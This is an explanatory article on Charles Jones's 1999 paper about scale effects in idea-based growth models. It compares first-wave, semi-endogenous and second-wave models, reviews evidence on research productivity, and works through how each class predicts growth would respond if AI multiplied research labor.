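# Charles Jones's "Growth: With or Without Scale Effects?" and its use in debates over AI and economic growth

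## The three classes of growth model in Jones's 1999 paper

*Growth: With or Without Scale Effects?* is a six-page survey of growth theory that Charles I. Jones, an economist at Stanford University, published in the *American Economic Review* in May 1999 (pages 139 to 144). It covers models in which income per person rises because people discover new ideas through research, and compares what happens to growth in these models when the economy, and with it the number of researchers, gets larger. In the models of the early 1990s, a larger economy grows permanently faster. In others, mostly from the middle of the decade, a larger economy becomes richer but does not grow faster in the long run. In the newest models, a larger economy makes more kinds of product, and the research effort behind each product stays the same.

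The question has come up again in discussions of AI, because software that can do research would enter such a model much as extra researchers do. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) lists machines that assist or replace human researchers among the forces that could keep growth from slowing, or even speed it up. How much they could affect growth depends heavily on which of the three answers is right.

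### Why ideas make size matter

All the models start from the economist Paul Romer's point that ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use an idea at once without using it up. In the working-paper version of *Growth* (1998), Jones gives the examples of a best-selling novel, a hit computer game and the redesigned Volkswagen Beetle. Writing the novel, programming the game and designing the car take a great deal of work, but that work only has to be done once. After that, making twice as many cars takes about twice as many workers and factories, but no new design.

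Suppose designing a car takes 100 worker-years and building each thousand cars takes one more. Then 200 worker-years yield 100,000 cars and 400 yield 300,000, so doubling the labor triples the output. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. It arises here only because the design work doesn't have to be repeated.

Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per head. Physical capital works differently. Jones points out in the 2022 article that an economy needs a million computers to give a million workers one each, while the code for a spreadsheet program has to be written only once. So if more people find more ideas, and everyone can use every idea, a larger population should make the average person better off. The three classes of model differ in how it does so.

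A *growth effect* is a permanent change in the growth rate of income per person. A *level effect* is a permanent change in the level of income per person, with growth returning to its old rate after a transition. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year instead of 2 is about 2.7 times as rich after a century as it would otherwise have been, and about 7 times as rich after two centuries, while a level effect of 20 percent stays at 20 percent.

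*Balanced growth* is a state in which every variable in the model grows at a constant rate, which may be zero. *Explosive growth* is growth whose rate keeps rising. Its strongest form is a *singularity*, where a variable reaches infinity in finite time. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and always grows at an annual rate equal to its own size reaches infinity after one year. Many explosive paths never reach infinity. If the growth rate doubles every 70 years, income becomes enormous but is still finite on any given date.

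### First-wave models: more researchers, faster growth

The first wave consists of Romer's model of 1990, Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman's of 1991, and Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's of 1992. Jones boiled them down to two equations. One describes the production of goods:

Y = A^σ · L_Y

Y is output, A the stock of ideas and L_Y the number of workers who make goods. The exponent σ (sigma), which is above zero, measures how strongly ideas raise output. The other equation describes the production of ideas:

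Ȧ/A = δ · L_A

Ȧ is the new knowledge produced per unit of time, so Ȧ/A is the growth rate of knowledge. L_A is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant measuring their productivity. To close the model, Jones assumed that a fixed share s of the labor force L does research, so L_A = sL and L_Y = (1−s)L.

Knowledge then grows at the rate δsL. Income per person is Y/L = (1−s)A^σ, and since s is constant, income per person grows σ times as fast as knowledge, at σδsL. (The working paper gives δsL for income as well, which is correct when σ equals 1.) With a constant population, this rate is constant too, and a government can raise it permanently by moving more people into research. Much of the appeal of these models was that policy could change long-run growth, which in the older theory came from technical progress determined outside the model.

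The trouble with the formula is that it includes L, which makes growth depend on the absolute number of researchers. A country of 200 million people should therefore grow twice as fast as an otherwise identical country of 100 million with no access to its ideas. The growth rate should also rise as the population grows. With population growth of 1 percent a year, the number of researchers doubles about every 70 years, so an economy that starts out growing at 2 percent should reach 4 percent after 70 years and 8 percent after 140.

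Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, compared this prediction with the American record. Income per person grew by 1.81 percent a year from 1880 to 1929 and by 1.75 percent a year from 1929 to 1987, while the number of scientists and engineers in research rose exponentially in the postwar decades. Jones judged the mismatch large enough to reject the models, even with the wide margins of error around average growth rates.

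### Semi-endogenous models: more researchers, higher income

Jones traced the problem to the equation for ideas. Multiplied through by A, it reads Ȧ = δ · L_A · A. When the stock of knowledge doubles, each researcher turns out exactly twice as much new knowledge as before. Past discoveries may well help present research, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if they helped in precisely this proportion. The semi-endogenous models, which Jones, Samuel Kortum and Paul Segerstrom developed between 1995 and 1998, replace the equation with a more general one:

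Ȧ = δ · L_A · A^φ, with φ below 1

The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing knowledge affects a researcher's output. Earlier discoveries make researchers more productive if φ is positive, and make new discoveries harder to find if it is negative. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2004) compares the negative case to a fishing pond, where each catch leaves fewer fish for the next angler. When φ is zero, the two effects cancel, and a researcher produces the same amount of new knowledge every year.

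Growth theory deals in percentages, though, and there the picture is less mixed. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of knowledge:

Ȧ/A = δ · L_A / A^(1−φ)

When φ is below 1, the right-hand side shrinks as A grows. A fixed number of researchers therefore achieves ever smaller percentage gains in A, even when φ is positive and each researcher discovers more in absolute terms than any predecessor did. The quantity 1−φ measures how fast these percentage gains shrink as A grows.

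To find the long-run growth rate, suppose that growth is balanced, so that Ȧ/A stays constant. The top and bottom of the fraction must then grow at the same rate. The number of researchers grows with the population, at rate n. The bottom, A^(1−φ), grows at 1−φ times the growth rate of A. Setting the two equal gives a growth rate of n/(1−φ) for knowledge, and income per person grows σ times as fast:

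long-run growth of income per person = σn/(1−φ)

The size of the population has dropped out of the formula and its growth rate has taken its place. Size matters for the level instead. Solving the same equation for A and putting the result into Y/L gives income per person at any date on the balanced path:

Y/L = (1−s) · [δ(1−φ)sL/n]^(σ/(1−φ))

Income per person is thus proportional to L^(σ/(1−φ)). If σ = 1 and φ = 0, an economy with twice the population is twice as rich per person, and income per person grows at the rate n in both economies. If φ is instead 0.5, the larger economy is four times as rich per person, and the growth rate in both is 2n.

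Research subsidies do not affect long-run growth here, because the research share s does not appear in the growth formula. Suppose a subsidy doubles the share of people in research. The growth rate of knowledge doubles at once. But knowledge now grows faster than the number of researchers, so each further 1% increase in knowledge takes more work, and growth falls back to n/(1−φ). The economy keeps the extra knowledge it gained in the meantime, which is the level effect. But the factor (1−s) shrinks as research takes people away from making goods, so beyond some point a higher research share makes the economy poorer.

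Growth can be slow to return to its long-run rate. In the 2022 article, Jones derives a formula for how long it takes to close half the gap. If population grows 1 percent a year and researchers don't duplicate each other's efforts, this takes about 40 years after the research share doubles. Anyone who watched such an economy for a decade or two could easily mistake the level effect for a growth effect.

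Exponential growth does, however, require population growth. If the number of researchers is constant and φ = 0, the economy adds the same amount of knowledge every year. Knowledge therefore rises without bound, but its percentage growth rate falls toward zero. The economist Christian Groth calls this arithmetic growth, as opposed to exponential growth, in *Robustness issues and scale effects* (2016). Economists often say loosely that growth "stops" in this case.

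The relevant population is that of all the countries that share ideas, so the formula is a poor guide to differences between individual countries. Luxembourg, for example, also uses ideas developed elsewhere. Jones also qualified the claim about policy. If people decide how many children to have, a policy that changes those decisions can change n and therefore long-run growth, sometimes in the opposite direction to the one intended. For example, a research subsidy may reduce long-run growth by drawing people into research and lowering the birth rate.

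This class explains the evidence that was a problem for the first wave of models. Segerstrom (1998) built a model of this kind to account for thirty years in which research employment rose sharply while patent counts stayed roughly constant and growth showed no upward trend. But many growth theorists were reluctant to accept such models, because they had turned to models of research partly to show how policy affects long-run growth. In this class, the long-run growth rate depends on population growth and on exponents that ordinary policy does not change.

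### Second-wave models: more researchers, more products

The second-wave models were meant to let policy affect long-run growth again without predicting ever faster growth. Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto, Aghion and Howitt in a 1998 book, and Elias Dinopoulos and Peter Thompson all built models in which research can improve an existing product or add a new one, and a larger economy adds products.

Young (1998), in *Growth without Scale Effects*, took the idea from Seabury C. Gilfillan, a museum curator who in the 1930s studied the history of merchant shipping. Gilfillan noticed that inventors tend to find many solutions to the same problem. A 1901 book listed twenty ways of doing what James Watt's "parallel motion" did for a steam engine's piston rod, and another book listed eighteen methods of contraception. If a larger market mostly leads to more such alternatives, and each needs its own researchers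 to improve it, total research can rise a great deal without any single product getting better faster.

In Young's model, competition produces this result. A firm has to pay a fixed cost before it can sell a product, and the cost is higher for a better product. When the population doubles, demand doubles and profits rise at first. New firms then enter with new products until the extra profit is gone, leaving twice as many products, each selling in the same quantity as before. How much a firm improves its product depends on how steeply research costs rise with quality compared with how steeply demand does. Population affects neither, so the pace of improvement does not change. Consumers still gain from the wider range of products, but that gain is a level effect.

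Jones's version leaves out the firms and keeps the arithmetic. Let B be the number of products, and let consumption C combine them as follows:

C = (∫₀ᴮ Yᵢ^(1/θ) di)^θ, with θ above 1

Yᵢ is the output of product i, and θ (theta) reflects how much people value variety. Each product follows a first-wave model, with φ = 1. The number of products is B = L^β, where L is population. The second-wave models set β (beta) equal to 1, so the number of products grows in proportion to population.

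The growth rate of knowledge about each product now depends on the researchers who work on that product, of whom there are sL/B:

Ȧ/A = δsL/B = δsL^(1−β)

With β = 1, productivity growth is δs, which doesn't depend on the size of the population. If an economy with 3 million researchers and 1 million products doubles in size, it has 6 million researchers and 2 million products, which is still three researchers per product. Productivity growth therefore doesn't speed up when the population rises, and it continues even when the population is constant. It increases with s, because a larger share of people in research means more researchers per product.

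To get from there to income, spread the workers who make goods evenly over the B products. Each product then has (1−s)L/B workers and an output of A^σ(1−s)L/B. With equal amounts of every product, C comes to B^θ times that output, so consumption per person is (1−s) · B^(θ−1) · A^σ. Its growth rate, with g_A for the growth rate of A, is

(θ−1)βn + σg_A

which for β = 1 becomes (θ−1)n + σδs.

The first term of equation (8) in Jones's working paper is θβn, and Jones repeats it in the 2004 chapter. This term ignores the fact that more products leave fewer workers on each. Young's full solution agrees with the smaller coefficient, because in it income per person rises with the number of products to the power θ−1, in Jones's notation. The difference does not affect how the models are sorted into classes, because either way the term is a positive constant times the rate of population growth.

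For Jones, a main attraction of these models was that policy could again affect long-run growth. In Young's own model, however, only some policies do. A subsidy that refunds a fixed share of every firm's research costs has no long-run effect, because it makes entry more profitable and new products absorb the money, leaving research per product unchanged. Only measures that reward larger improvements, such as a subsidy that rises with the size of the quality gain, raise long-run growth. In Jones's simplified version, the number of products depends only on population, so moving more people into research increases the research on each product and raises growth.

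### Scale effects in all three classes

The first term of the growth formula, (θ−1)n, means that a larger population still makes people richer in the second-wave models, by increasing variety. Jones closed the survey by extending this observation to the whole literature, where every model has a scale effect on either the growth rate or the level of income per person. The papers by Young, by Segerstrom, and by Dinopoulos and Thompson have "growth without scale effects" in their titles, but their models remove only the effect of size on long-run growth. In the 2004 chapter, Jones called the scale effect on long-run growth "strong" and the one on the level of income "weak". He argued that rejecting the weak kind largely means rejecting the idea-based theory of growth.

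## How two parameters decide which class applies, and what the evidence shows

The three classes differ in the values they give to φ and β, and Jones combined them in a single equation. To get it, Jones kept the second-wave setup, with B = L^β products, but left φ open instead of fixing it at 1. Knowledge about each product then grows at the rate

g_A = δs · L^(1−β) / A^(1−φ)

The part sL^(1−β) is the number of researchers per product. It rises with the population when β is below 1, because products then multiply more slowly than people, and falls when β is above 1. The part A^(1−φ) measures how much harder the next 1% improvement has become. If the population grows at a constant rate n, the possible outcomes are:

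| φ | β | Productivity growth (g_A) in the long run | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | constant at δs | second-wave |
| 1 | below 1 | keeps rising with the population | first-wave |
| 1 | above 1 | falls toward zero | semi-endogenous |
| below 1 | below 1 | settles at (1−β)n/(1−φ) | semi-endogenous |
| below 1 | 1 or more | falls toward zero | semi-endogenous |
| above 1 | 1 or less | reaches infinity in finite time | explosive |
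| above 1 | above 1 | depends on the starting point | explosive or semi-endogenous |

When productivity growth falls toward zero, income per person still rises because the variety of products keeps growing. Income per person then grows at the rate (θ−1)βn, which is proportional to the population growth rate n, so Jones counts these cases as semi-endogenous.

The last row needs a short derivation. With both parameters above 1, growing knowledge speeds research up while the growing number of products spreads it thinner. From the combined equation, the growth rate of g_A itself is

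(φ−1)g_A − (β−1)n

Growth therefore accelerates only if g_A starts above (β−1)n/(φ−1). With φ = 1.1, β = 1.2 and population growth of 1 percent a year, the threshold is 2 percent. Productivity growth then accelerates to a singularity if it starts at 2.1 percent but fades away if it starts at 1.9 percent.

### The knife-edge objection

Jones plotted these cases with φ and β on the axes. The semi-endogenous and explosive cases fill whole regions, the first-wave models lie on a line, and the second-wave models occupy a single point. A result that holds only when a parameter equals one exact value rests on a *knife-edge condition*. The first-wave models have one such condition, φ = 1, and the second-wave models also need β = 1. Young had already worked out that relaxing this second condition could bring back a scale effect on growth, positive or negative.

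The objection matters more over longer time spans. Suppose φ = 1 but β is 0.9 instead of 1, and productivity grows by 2 percent a year. Doubling the population raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.1, to only about 2.14 percent. With population growth of 1 percent a year, productivity growth would take about 700 years to reach 4 percent.

The same goes for φ. With a constant population and φ = 1.05, growth that starts at 2 percent a year leads to a singularity, but only after 1,000 years. With φ = 0.95, growth slows, taking the same 1,000 years to fall to 1 percent. After the first century the two economies would be growing at 2.2 and 1.8 percent, a difference that ordinary fluctuations could easily hide.

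An economy whose parameters are both close to 1 can behave for a very long time as if they were exactly 1. Jones accepted this, writing that the second-wave models would describe growth well if both parameters were approximately 1. The objection that these models need both parameters to equal exactly 1 is strongest against claims about the very long run, or about changes much larger than any in the historical record. How well the models fit the past century depends on how close to 1 the parameters are.

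One can also raise this objection against the semi-endogenous models, because they assume that the population grows by a constant percentage, which is also an exact linear relationship. In the 2022 article, Jones answers that population growth is a historical fact and that reproduction is linear by nature, as when one cell becomes two and two become four. Nothing comparable makes the discovery of ideas proportional to the ideas already discovered. This is a good reason to make the population equation linear, but it doesn't guarantee that the population growth rate n will stay above zero.

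Pietro Peretto, a Duke University economist and a founder of the second wave, rejects the objection. In *Robust endogenous growth* (2016), Peretto argued that models in which competition determines the number of firms need no knife-edge conditions. In the 2018 journal version, Peretto derived constant growth for "a thick set of parameter values".

In this account, firms respond to departures from the exact values. Suppose firms' productivity rises more than proportionally with knowledge. As in Young's model, higher profits then attract new firms, which shrinks each firm's market share until the return on its research falls back to its original level. In Jones's notation, this roughly amounts to making B proportional to L · A^(φ−1) instead of L^β. Research per product then falls just fast enough to cancel the effect of φ, and g_A is constant whatever φ is. Massari and Peretto (2026), in *Super-robust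 endogenous growth*, extend the result to increasing, constant and decreasing returns.

This is a reasonable answer to the charge that constant growth would be a coincidence, because markets often push profits back to a normal level. But growth stays constant only if entry offsets φ exactly, which depends on what a new firm must pay to get started. If that cost rises faster than profits, too few firms enter and growth accelerates. The model may therefore still need an exact condition, but on the cost of entry instead of in the research equation.

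### Measuring research productivity

Jones concluded in 1999 that determining which class was right required estimates of φ and β. The best-known attempt to supply some evidence is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which measures research productivity as the growth rate of knowledge divided by the number of researchers. This ratio is constant if φ = 1 and falls as knowledge accumulates if φ is below 1.

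For the whole US economy, they measured the growth of knowledge by the growth of total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labor and capital. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the average earnings of college-educated men. This converts dollars into a number of people and gives less weight to less talented researchers, as long as they earn less.

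In the 2017 working-paper version, research effort measured in this way rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or 4.3 percent a year, while productivity growth fell somewhat. Research productivity therefore dropped by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

Dividing the annual decline in research productivity by the annual growth of knowledge gives 1−φ. (Bloom and colleagues call this quantity β, but it is unrelated to Jones's β of 1999.) The working paper's estimate is 3.4 for the whole economy, and Jones uses a rounded 3 in the 2022 article. That puts φ at about −2, far enough below 1 that a researcher today adds less to knowledge than one in the past, even in absolute terms.

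This alone doesn't refute the second-wave models, because the calculation uses the total number of researchers, while growth in those models depends on the number per product. But growth in the number of products can offset only part of the rise in researchers. If the population grew by about 1 percent a year and the number of products grew at the same rate, research per product still grew by more than 3 percent a year, or roughly tenfold over the period. With φ = 1, productivity growth should also have risen tenfold.

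Bloom and colleagues also looked at individual products, where growth in the number of products can't distort the results. Their clearest case is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, a steady growth rate of 35 percent a year. Sustaining that rate took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, or 8 times as much by the narrowest count of relevant research.

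Research productivity can fall quickly even when 1−φ is low, as it has in chip research. It fell by 6.8 percent a year, faster than in the economy as a whole, but knowledge grew by 35 percent a year, so 1−φ is only about 0.2. Chip research is therefore much nearer to φ = 1 than the economy-wide figure suggests.

Research productivity also fell in most of the other cases. For corn, it fell by 6 to 10 percent a year from 1969 to 2009, depending on which research one counts. For cotton, one of the two measures rose slightly. In cancer research, the years of life saved per clinical trial rose in the decade before the mid-1980s and then fell steeply until 2006, so ideas in a field can get easier to find before they get harder.

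Because some second-wave models treat each firm as a separate product, Bloom and colleagues repeated the exercise with companies listed on US stock markets. Among 469 firms followed over three decades, research effort rose 3.8-fold on average, while sales growth per unit of research fell by a factor of about nine. Fewer than 5 percent of the firms had roughly constant research productivity. This evidence is weaker than the case studies, since sales can grow or stall for many reasons other than new ideas, and a firm that survives for decades may slow down because it has become large. Still, none of these data offer much support for φ = 1 within a product line.

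### New products with room for improvement

Perhaps research on every product line eventually yields less and less, but new lines keep replacing old ones, as digital cameras replaced film. Bloom and colleagues considered the extreme case, in which all growth comes from new products. Research productivity should then be constant for the economy as a whole, and it isn't. Their answer doesn't cover a mixed case, in which firms improve products for a while and then lose out to newcomers, and the number of products also grows with the population.

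Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) model this mixed case in *Resetting the Innovation Clock*. A firm improves its product until a random event exhausts the scope for further improvement, which in their calibration happens after a little over four years on average. The product then falls behind the others and eventually leaves the market, while new firms introduce products that can still be improved. Research on each product eventually stops yielding improvements, but the economy as a whole keeps growing at a constant rate that policy can change.

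The model's parameters are set to match US data on business establishments and income growth of 2 percent a year. Greater variety contributes 0.33 percentage points of that growth and better quality the other 1.67. If population growth falls from 1 percent to zero, the contribution from variety disappears. But new products start out at below-average quality, so a smaller net inflow of them lowers the average less, which adds back 0.11 points. Income growth therefore falls only to 1.78 percent, whereas in a semi-endogenous model it would eventually fall to zero.

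The 1.78 percent figure illustrates how the model works but isn't evidence that the model is right, because the 2 percent it starts from was an input. Aghion and colleagues describe the calibration as a simple exercise. The result depends on two assumptions. One is that the cost of entry rises in step with wages, so that the number of products keeps pace with the population. Aghion and colleagues support this assumption with research by Peter Klenow and Huiyu Li, who found that revenue per US firm rises with productivity, which suggests that entry costs do too.

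The other assumption is that a new product's initial quality is proportional to the average quality of existing products, so new products benefit from what was learned making earlier ones. If they always started at the same fixed level, quality growth would stall and the model would become semi-endogenous. There is evidence that later generations of US manufacturing plants started out more productive than earlier ones. But this doesn't establish strict proportionality, which is another exact condition, like φ = 1. The model also doesn't explain why research effort per person could rise so much without raising growth, because that effort is constant on the model's balanced growth path.

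### The case against so much variety

The economist Philip Trammell has raised a different kind of objection to the second-wave models. They imply that an economy could grow much faster by making fewer products, because growth in these models depends on research per product and new products only dilute that research.

Suppose that in Jones's version of the model the population is constant, productivity grows by 2 percent a year, and people value variety as much as Aghion and colleagues assume. Halving the number of products then makes everyone about 21 percent poorer at once. But each remaining product now has twice as many researchers, so growth doubles to 4 percent a year. After about 12 years people are as well off as they would have been without the change, and their lead grows every year after that.

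In *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026), Trammell estimates the value of a more drastic version, in which variety shrinks permanently to early modern levels. ("Schumpeterian" is another name for the second-wave approach, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter.) Under standard assumptions, this would be worth about as much as a hundredfold rise in income. Some waste is plausible, because patents and trade secrets give inventors a reason to create a new variety instead of improving an existing one, but it is hard to believe that so large a gain has gone unused.

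A defender of the second wave can avoid this problem by assuming severely diminishing returns to research on each product. If a hundred engineers improve a car hardly faster than ten do, moving engineers over from abandoned products achieves little. Aghion and colleagues made a related assumption, that there is an upper limit on how fast any product can improve. Trammell considers severely diminishing returns empirically questionable. Assuming them also comes close to ruling out a scale effect on growth from the start, so the growing number of products explains little. Some limit on the speed of improvement does seem reasonable, since even a very large team needs time to build and test things, but it is unclear whether returns were already that poor at the team sizes of the past.

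### Statistical tests

The best evidence for the second wave concerns its prediction about the number of products. According to Aghion and colleagues, Christopher Laincz and Peretto found in 2006 that the number of firms in the United States grows with the population, while the number of research workers per firm is roughly stable. If the number of firms is a fair proxy for the number of products, β is close to 1.

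These findings are hard to reconcile with those of Bloom and colleagues. If the number of firms grows as fast as the population and research workers per firm hold steady, then research workers per person must hold steady too. But Bloom and colleagues found that research effort grew much faster than the population. Part of the difference may come from their measure for the whole economy, which includes spending on software, books and films. In any case, a β of 1 is only one of the two conditions the second wave needs, and stable research per firm doesn't show that this research yields constant growth.

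Massari and Peretto tested the other half indirectly. In their model, the returns to firms' knowledge determine how quickly an economy approaches its long-run growth rate from different distances. From a panel of countries since the industrial revolution, they inferred that the returns are increasing. Bloom and colleagues found nearly the opposite, but the two studies measured different things. Massari and Peretto inferred the returns from movements in national income, using a model in which entry already keeps long-run growth constant, while Bloom and colleagues compared research with its results more directly.

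*New results and a model of scale effects on growth* (Luintel and Pourpourides, 2026) is a recent test of scale effects. Growth rates fluctuate around a stable average while research rises over time, so relating one to the other can produce spurious results. Luintel and Pourpourides dealt with this by including research workers and research capital spending together, since the two share a common trend.

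In 26 emerging economies between 1988 and 2016, more research was associated with faster growth. For example, a 10 percent larger research workforce was associated with income growth about 0.4 percentage points higher. Without China and India, the estimate for workers was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but the estimate for capital spending remained significant. In 19 rich countries between 1965 and 2016, no significant effect was found for either.

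The result for rich countries is further evidence against the first wave, but it doesn't show which of the other two classes is right. Luintel and Pourpourides attribute the effect in emerging economies to a transition that fades as knowledge accumulates, and they explain it with a semi-endogenous model. Research may also help poorer countries adopt technology that already exists elsewhere, which would raise growth temporarily under any of the three classes.

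Such transitions are the main reason decades of data have not settled the matter. If a semi-endogenous economy grows at 2 percent a year and its long-run rate is 1 percent, Jones's formula implies that half the gap closes in 14 years when 1−φ is 3, the economy-wide estimate. Half a century of data might reveal a transition that fast. When 1−φ is 0.2, the value for computer chips, closing half the gap takes about 200 years.

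## What each class predicts if AI multiplies research labor from outside

Jones's 1999 paper doesn't mention AI, but its equations need only an amount of research labor, and software that does research can supply some of it. The simplest way to include AI is to add its labor from outside, much as immigration adds people, so that the amount doesn't depend on how fast the economy grows.

AI researchers differ from human ones in one way that matters to the equations: adding them takes nobody away from making goods.

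But ten times as much research labor is a stronger assumption than ten times as many AI researchers. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desktops as they did in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times as productive. Someone still has to decide which hypothesis to test. Jones calls such tasks "weak links" and expects them to delay the large gains until machines can do nearly all of them. A tenfold rise in research labor therefore means ten times as much research gets done at a given state of knowledge, however many machines that takes.

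AI could add research labor once, for example when a new system comes into wide use, or add more every year. These two cases have very different effects on growth.

### A single tenfold increase

Suppose an economy is growing at 2 percent a year when its research labor rises tenfold overnight. In the first-wave models, growth is proportional to the number of researchers, so it jumps to 20 percent and stays there as long as research labor remains constant. After ten years, income per person is about 7.4 times its starting level, compared with 1.2 times without the increase in research labor.

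For the semi-endogenous case, let σ = 1 and 1−φ = 3.1, which is close to the estimates for the whole US economy. Steady growth of 2 percent a year then requires research effort to rise by 6.2 percent a year, because 6.2/3.1 = 2. That is faster than the 4.3 percent a year that Bloom and colleagues measured, so the example doesn't reproduce American history. It starts on a balanced growth path so that any change in growth comes from AI.

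Growth again jumps to 20 percent, but then falls back, as it does after a research subsidy. Let z be the amount of research that a 1 percent improvement now requires, relative to what it would have required on the old path. Growth is then 20%/z. Since z equals the ratio of new to old knowledge raised to the power 3.1, it rises 3.1 times as fast as that ratio, and solving the resulting equation gives

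z(t) = 10 − 9e^(−0.062t)

where t is the number of years since the jump. At the start z is 1. It approaches 10, at which point the added difficulty has used up the whole tenfold increase in research.

| Years after the jump | Semi-endogenous: growth | Semi-endogenous: income relative to old path | First wave: growth | First wave: income relative to old path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.0 | 20% | 1.0 |
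| 1 | 13.0% | 1.15 | 20% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 5.9% | 1.5 | 20% | 2.5 |
| 10 | 3.9% | 1.7 | 20% | 6.0 |
| 20 | 2.7% | 1.9 | 20% | 37 |
| 50 | 2.1% | 2.1 | 20% | 8,100 |

In the semi-endogenous economy, income eventually reaches 10^(1/3.1), or about 2.1, times its old path. Jones made a similar calculation for human researchers, with an exponent of 1/3. If economic development in China, India and elsewhere tripled the world's researchers, incomes would eventually be 1.44 times as high, and a sevenfold increase would make them 1.91 times as high. Educating that many people takes generations, but AI could spread much faster.

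The initial 20 percent growth rate depends on the researchers all arriving at once. If research labor instead rises tenfold over twenty years, on top of its usual growth, income growth climbs gradually to about 5.4 percent and then falls back. The long-run gain in income is the same in both cases.

The outcome is far more sensitive to 1−φ. With the value of 0.2 found for computer chips, growth would still be almost 15 percent after ten years, and income would eventually reach 100,000 times the level on its old path. For the first decade or so, the economy would behave much like one in a first-wave model. Estimates for the whole economy are far from 0.2, but a forecast that extends the chip industry's experience to everything else comes close to assuming a growth effect.

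### Whether new products absorb the AI researchers

In the second-wave models, growth depends on the number of researchers per product, and the number of products, B, is proportional to L. Jones used L for both the population and the labor force and had no reason to distinguish them. AI researchers add to the labor force but not to the population, and the equation B = L doesn't specify which of the two determines the number of products.

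If the number of products follows the human population, each product gets ten times as much research. AI then acts like a higher research share s, and productivity growth rises permanently from 2 to 20 percent. If the number of products instead follows all research labor, including AI, there are soon ten times as many products with the same research on each. Productivity growth stays at 2 percent, and people gain only from the greater variety, which is a level effect. If they value variety as much as Aghion and colleagues assume, income rises by a factor of 10^(1/3), or about 2.2. This gain is close to the one in the semi-endogenous example only by coincidence, because the two depend on different parameters.

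*Growth with Quality-Improving Innovations* (Aghion and Howitt 2004) derives a formula in which growth is proportional to L/m, the labor force divided by the number of products. This is because the profit from a better product depends on the size of its market, and more products mean a smaller market for each. AI systems that do research make it cheaper, but they don't buy anything, so they don't enlarge the market directly. In this model, if research became ten times cheaper and m stayed the same, growth would rise about tenfold. However, cheaper research is also a reason to launch new products, which would raise m.

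In Young's model, a subsidy that refunds a fixed share of all research costs increases the number of products but not long-run growth. AI that made all research cheaper by the same proportion would probably have a similar effect. The model by Aghion and colleagues separates the research that creates a product from the development that improves it, and how fast firms improve their products depends on the ratio of these two costs. If AI cuts both to a tenth, the ratio doesn't change and neither does long-run growth. If AI makes only development cheaper, growth rises. If it makes only the creation of new products cheaper, long-run growth falls, because the additional competitors reduce what an existing firm can earn by improving its product.

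Free entry gives some reason to expect the number of products to follow AI labor. But launching a product also takes factories, staff and customers with time to try it, none of which AI researchers supply, so products might multiply less than research does. If their number rose fourfold while research rose tenfold, each product would have 2.5 times as much research, and long-run growth would rise from 2 to 5 percent. Growth stays the same only if products and research increase in exact proportion. Small departures from proportionality matter more with AI because it could multiply research labor by a very large number. If the number of products rises with research labor to the power 0.9, a tenfold increase in research lifts growth from 2 to 2.5 percent, and a thousandfold increase lifts it to 4 percent.

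The outcome also depends on how quickly new products appear. In a footnote, Jones suggests that labor might produce new products the same way it produces ideas. In the simplest version, each worker creates a fixed number of products a year. If AI also multiplies this labor tenfold, and labor otherwise grows by 1 percent a year, the number of products takes decades to catch up. Meanwhile, each product gets far more research labor than before. Productivity growth starts at 20 percent and is still about 11 percent after ten years and 4.4 percent after fifty. It eventually returns to 2 percent, but by then productivity is a hundred times as high as it would have been otherwise.

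That figure is based on the assumption that products never disappear. If a tenth of them left the market every year, the adjustment would be much faster, and productivity would eventually rise only about 1.5-fold. Either way, "products follow AI labor" describes where the economy ends up, and the adjustment can raise income a good deal.

### A speed limit, or fewer products

These calculations assume that a product improves in proportion to the research on it. In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Trammell finds it fairly plausible that there is instead a maximum rate at which anyone can improve a given product, as in the model by Aghion and colleagues. If the maximum were 5 percent a year, a tenfold increase in research could raise growth from 2 percent to no more than 5, even with the number of products fixed.

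Young's model sets no strict maximum on the rate of progress, but the returns to research diminish so severely that the lack of one hardly matters. Trammell describes progress as proportional to the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of researchers. Taken literally, this means that going from 1,000 researchers on a product to 10,000 would speed up its improvement by only about 15 percent.

Even with a speed limit on research, growth could be explosive if machines also took over production. Robots could then build more robots, and better technology would let them do so ever faster. The growth rate would keep rising, though perhaps slowly, but income would not become infinite in finite time.

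Trammell's other possibility follows from the objection that second-wave economies waste research on too many products. If so, AI researchers could produce very fast growth just by concentrating on fewer products, even if there were no more of them than there were human researchers several generations ago. For example, cutting the number of products to a tenth would raise growth from 2 to 20 percent with no additional research labor.

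Trammell thinks this is much less plausible. It is also unclear why AI would change much. Companies that own AI researchers would spread them over many products too, in the hope of a patent or a trade secret, unless a single owner or a government directed the research.

Profit could also limit growth in another way, because cheap AI researchers don't guarantee that anyone will want to pay for much more research. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, note that in many Schumpeterian models an innovator earns money only until someone else makes a better version. If improvements came much faster, each would earn money for a shorter time, and firms would invest less in them. They cite a 2019 model by Aghion and coauthors in which AI speeds up one of two stages of research but growth falls because success in the other stage becomes less profitable.

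### Research labor that grows every year

In the semi-endogenous models, a one-time increase in research labor leaves long-run income growth unchanged, but faster sustained growth in research labor raises it. If AI makes total research labor grow by 30 percent a year, the long-run formula gives income growth of 30/3.1, or about 9.7 percent. Starting from 2 percent, income growth would reach 5 percent after about five years and 8 percent after ten. It would then approach 9.7 percent, stay near it while research labor kept growing at that rate, and fall back once that stopped.

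Total research labor is the relevant quantity. If AI does only 1 percent of research at first and its labor grows by 30 percent a year, while human research effort continues to grow by 6.2 percent, AI will take about 19 years to do half of the research. Until then, most of the growth in AI labor has little effect on the total.

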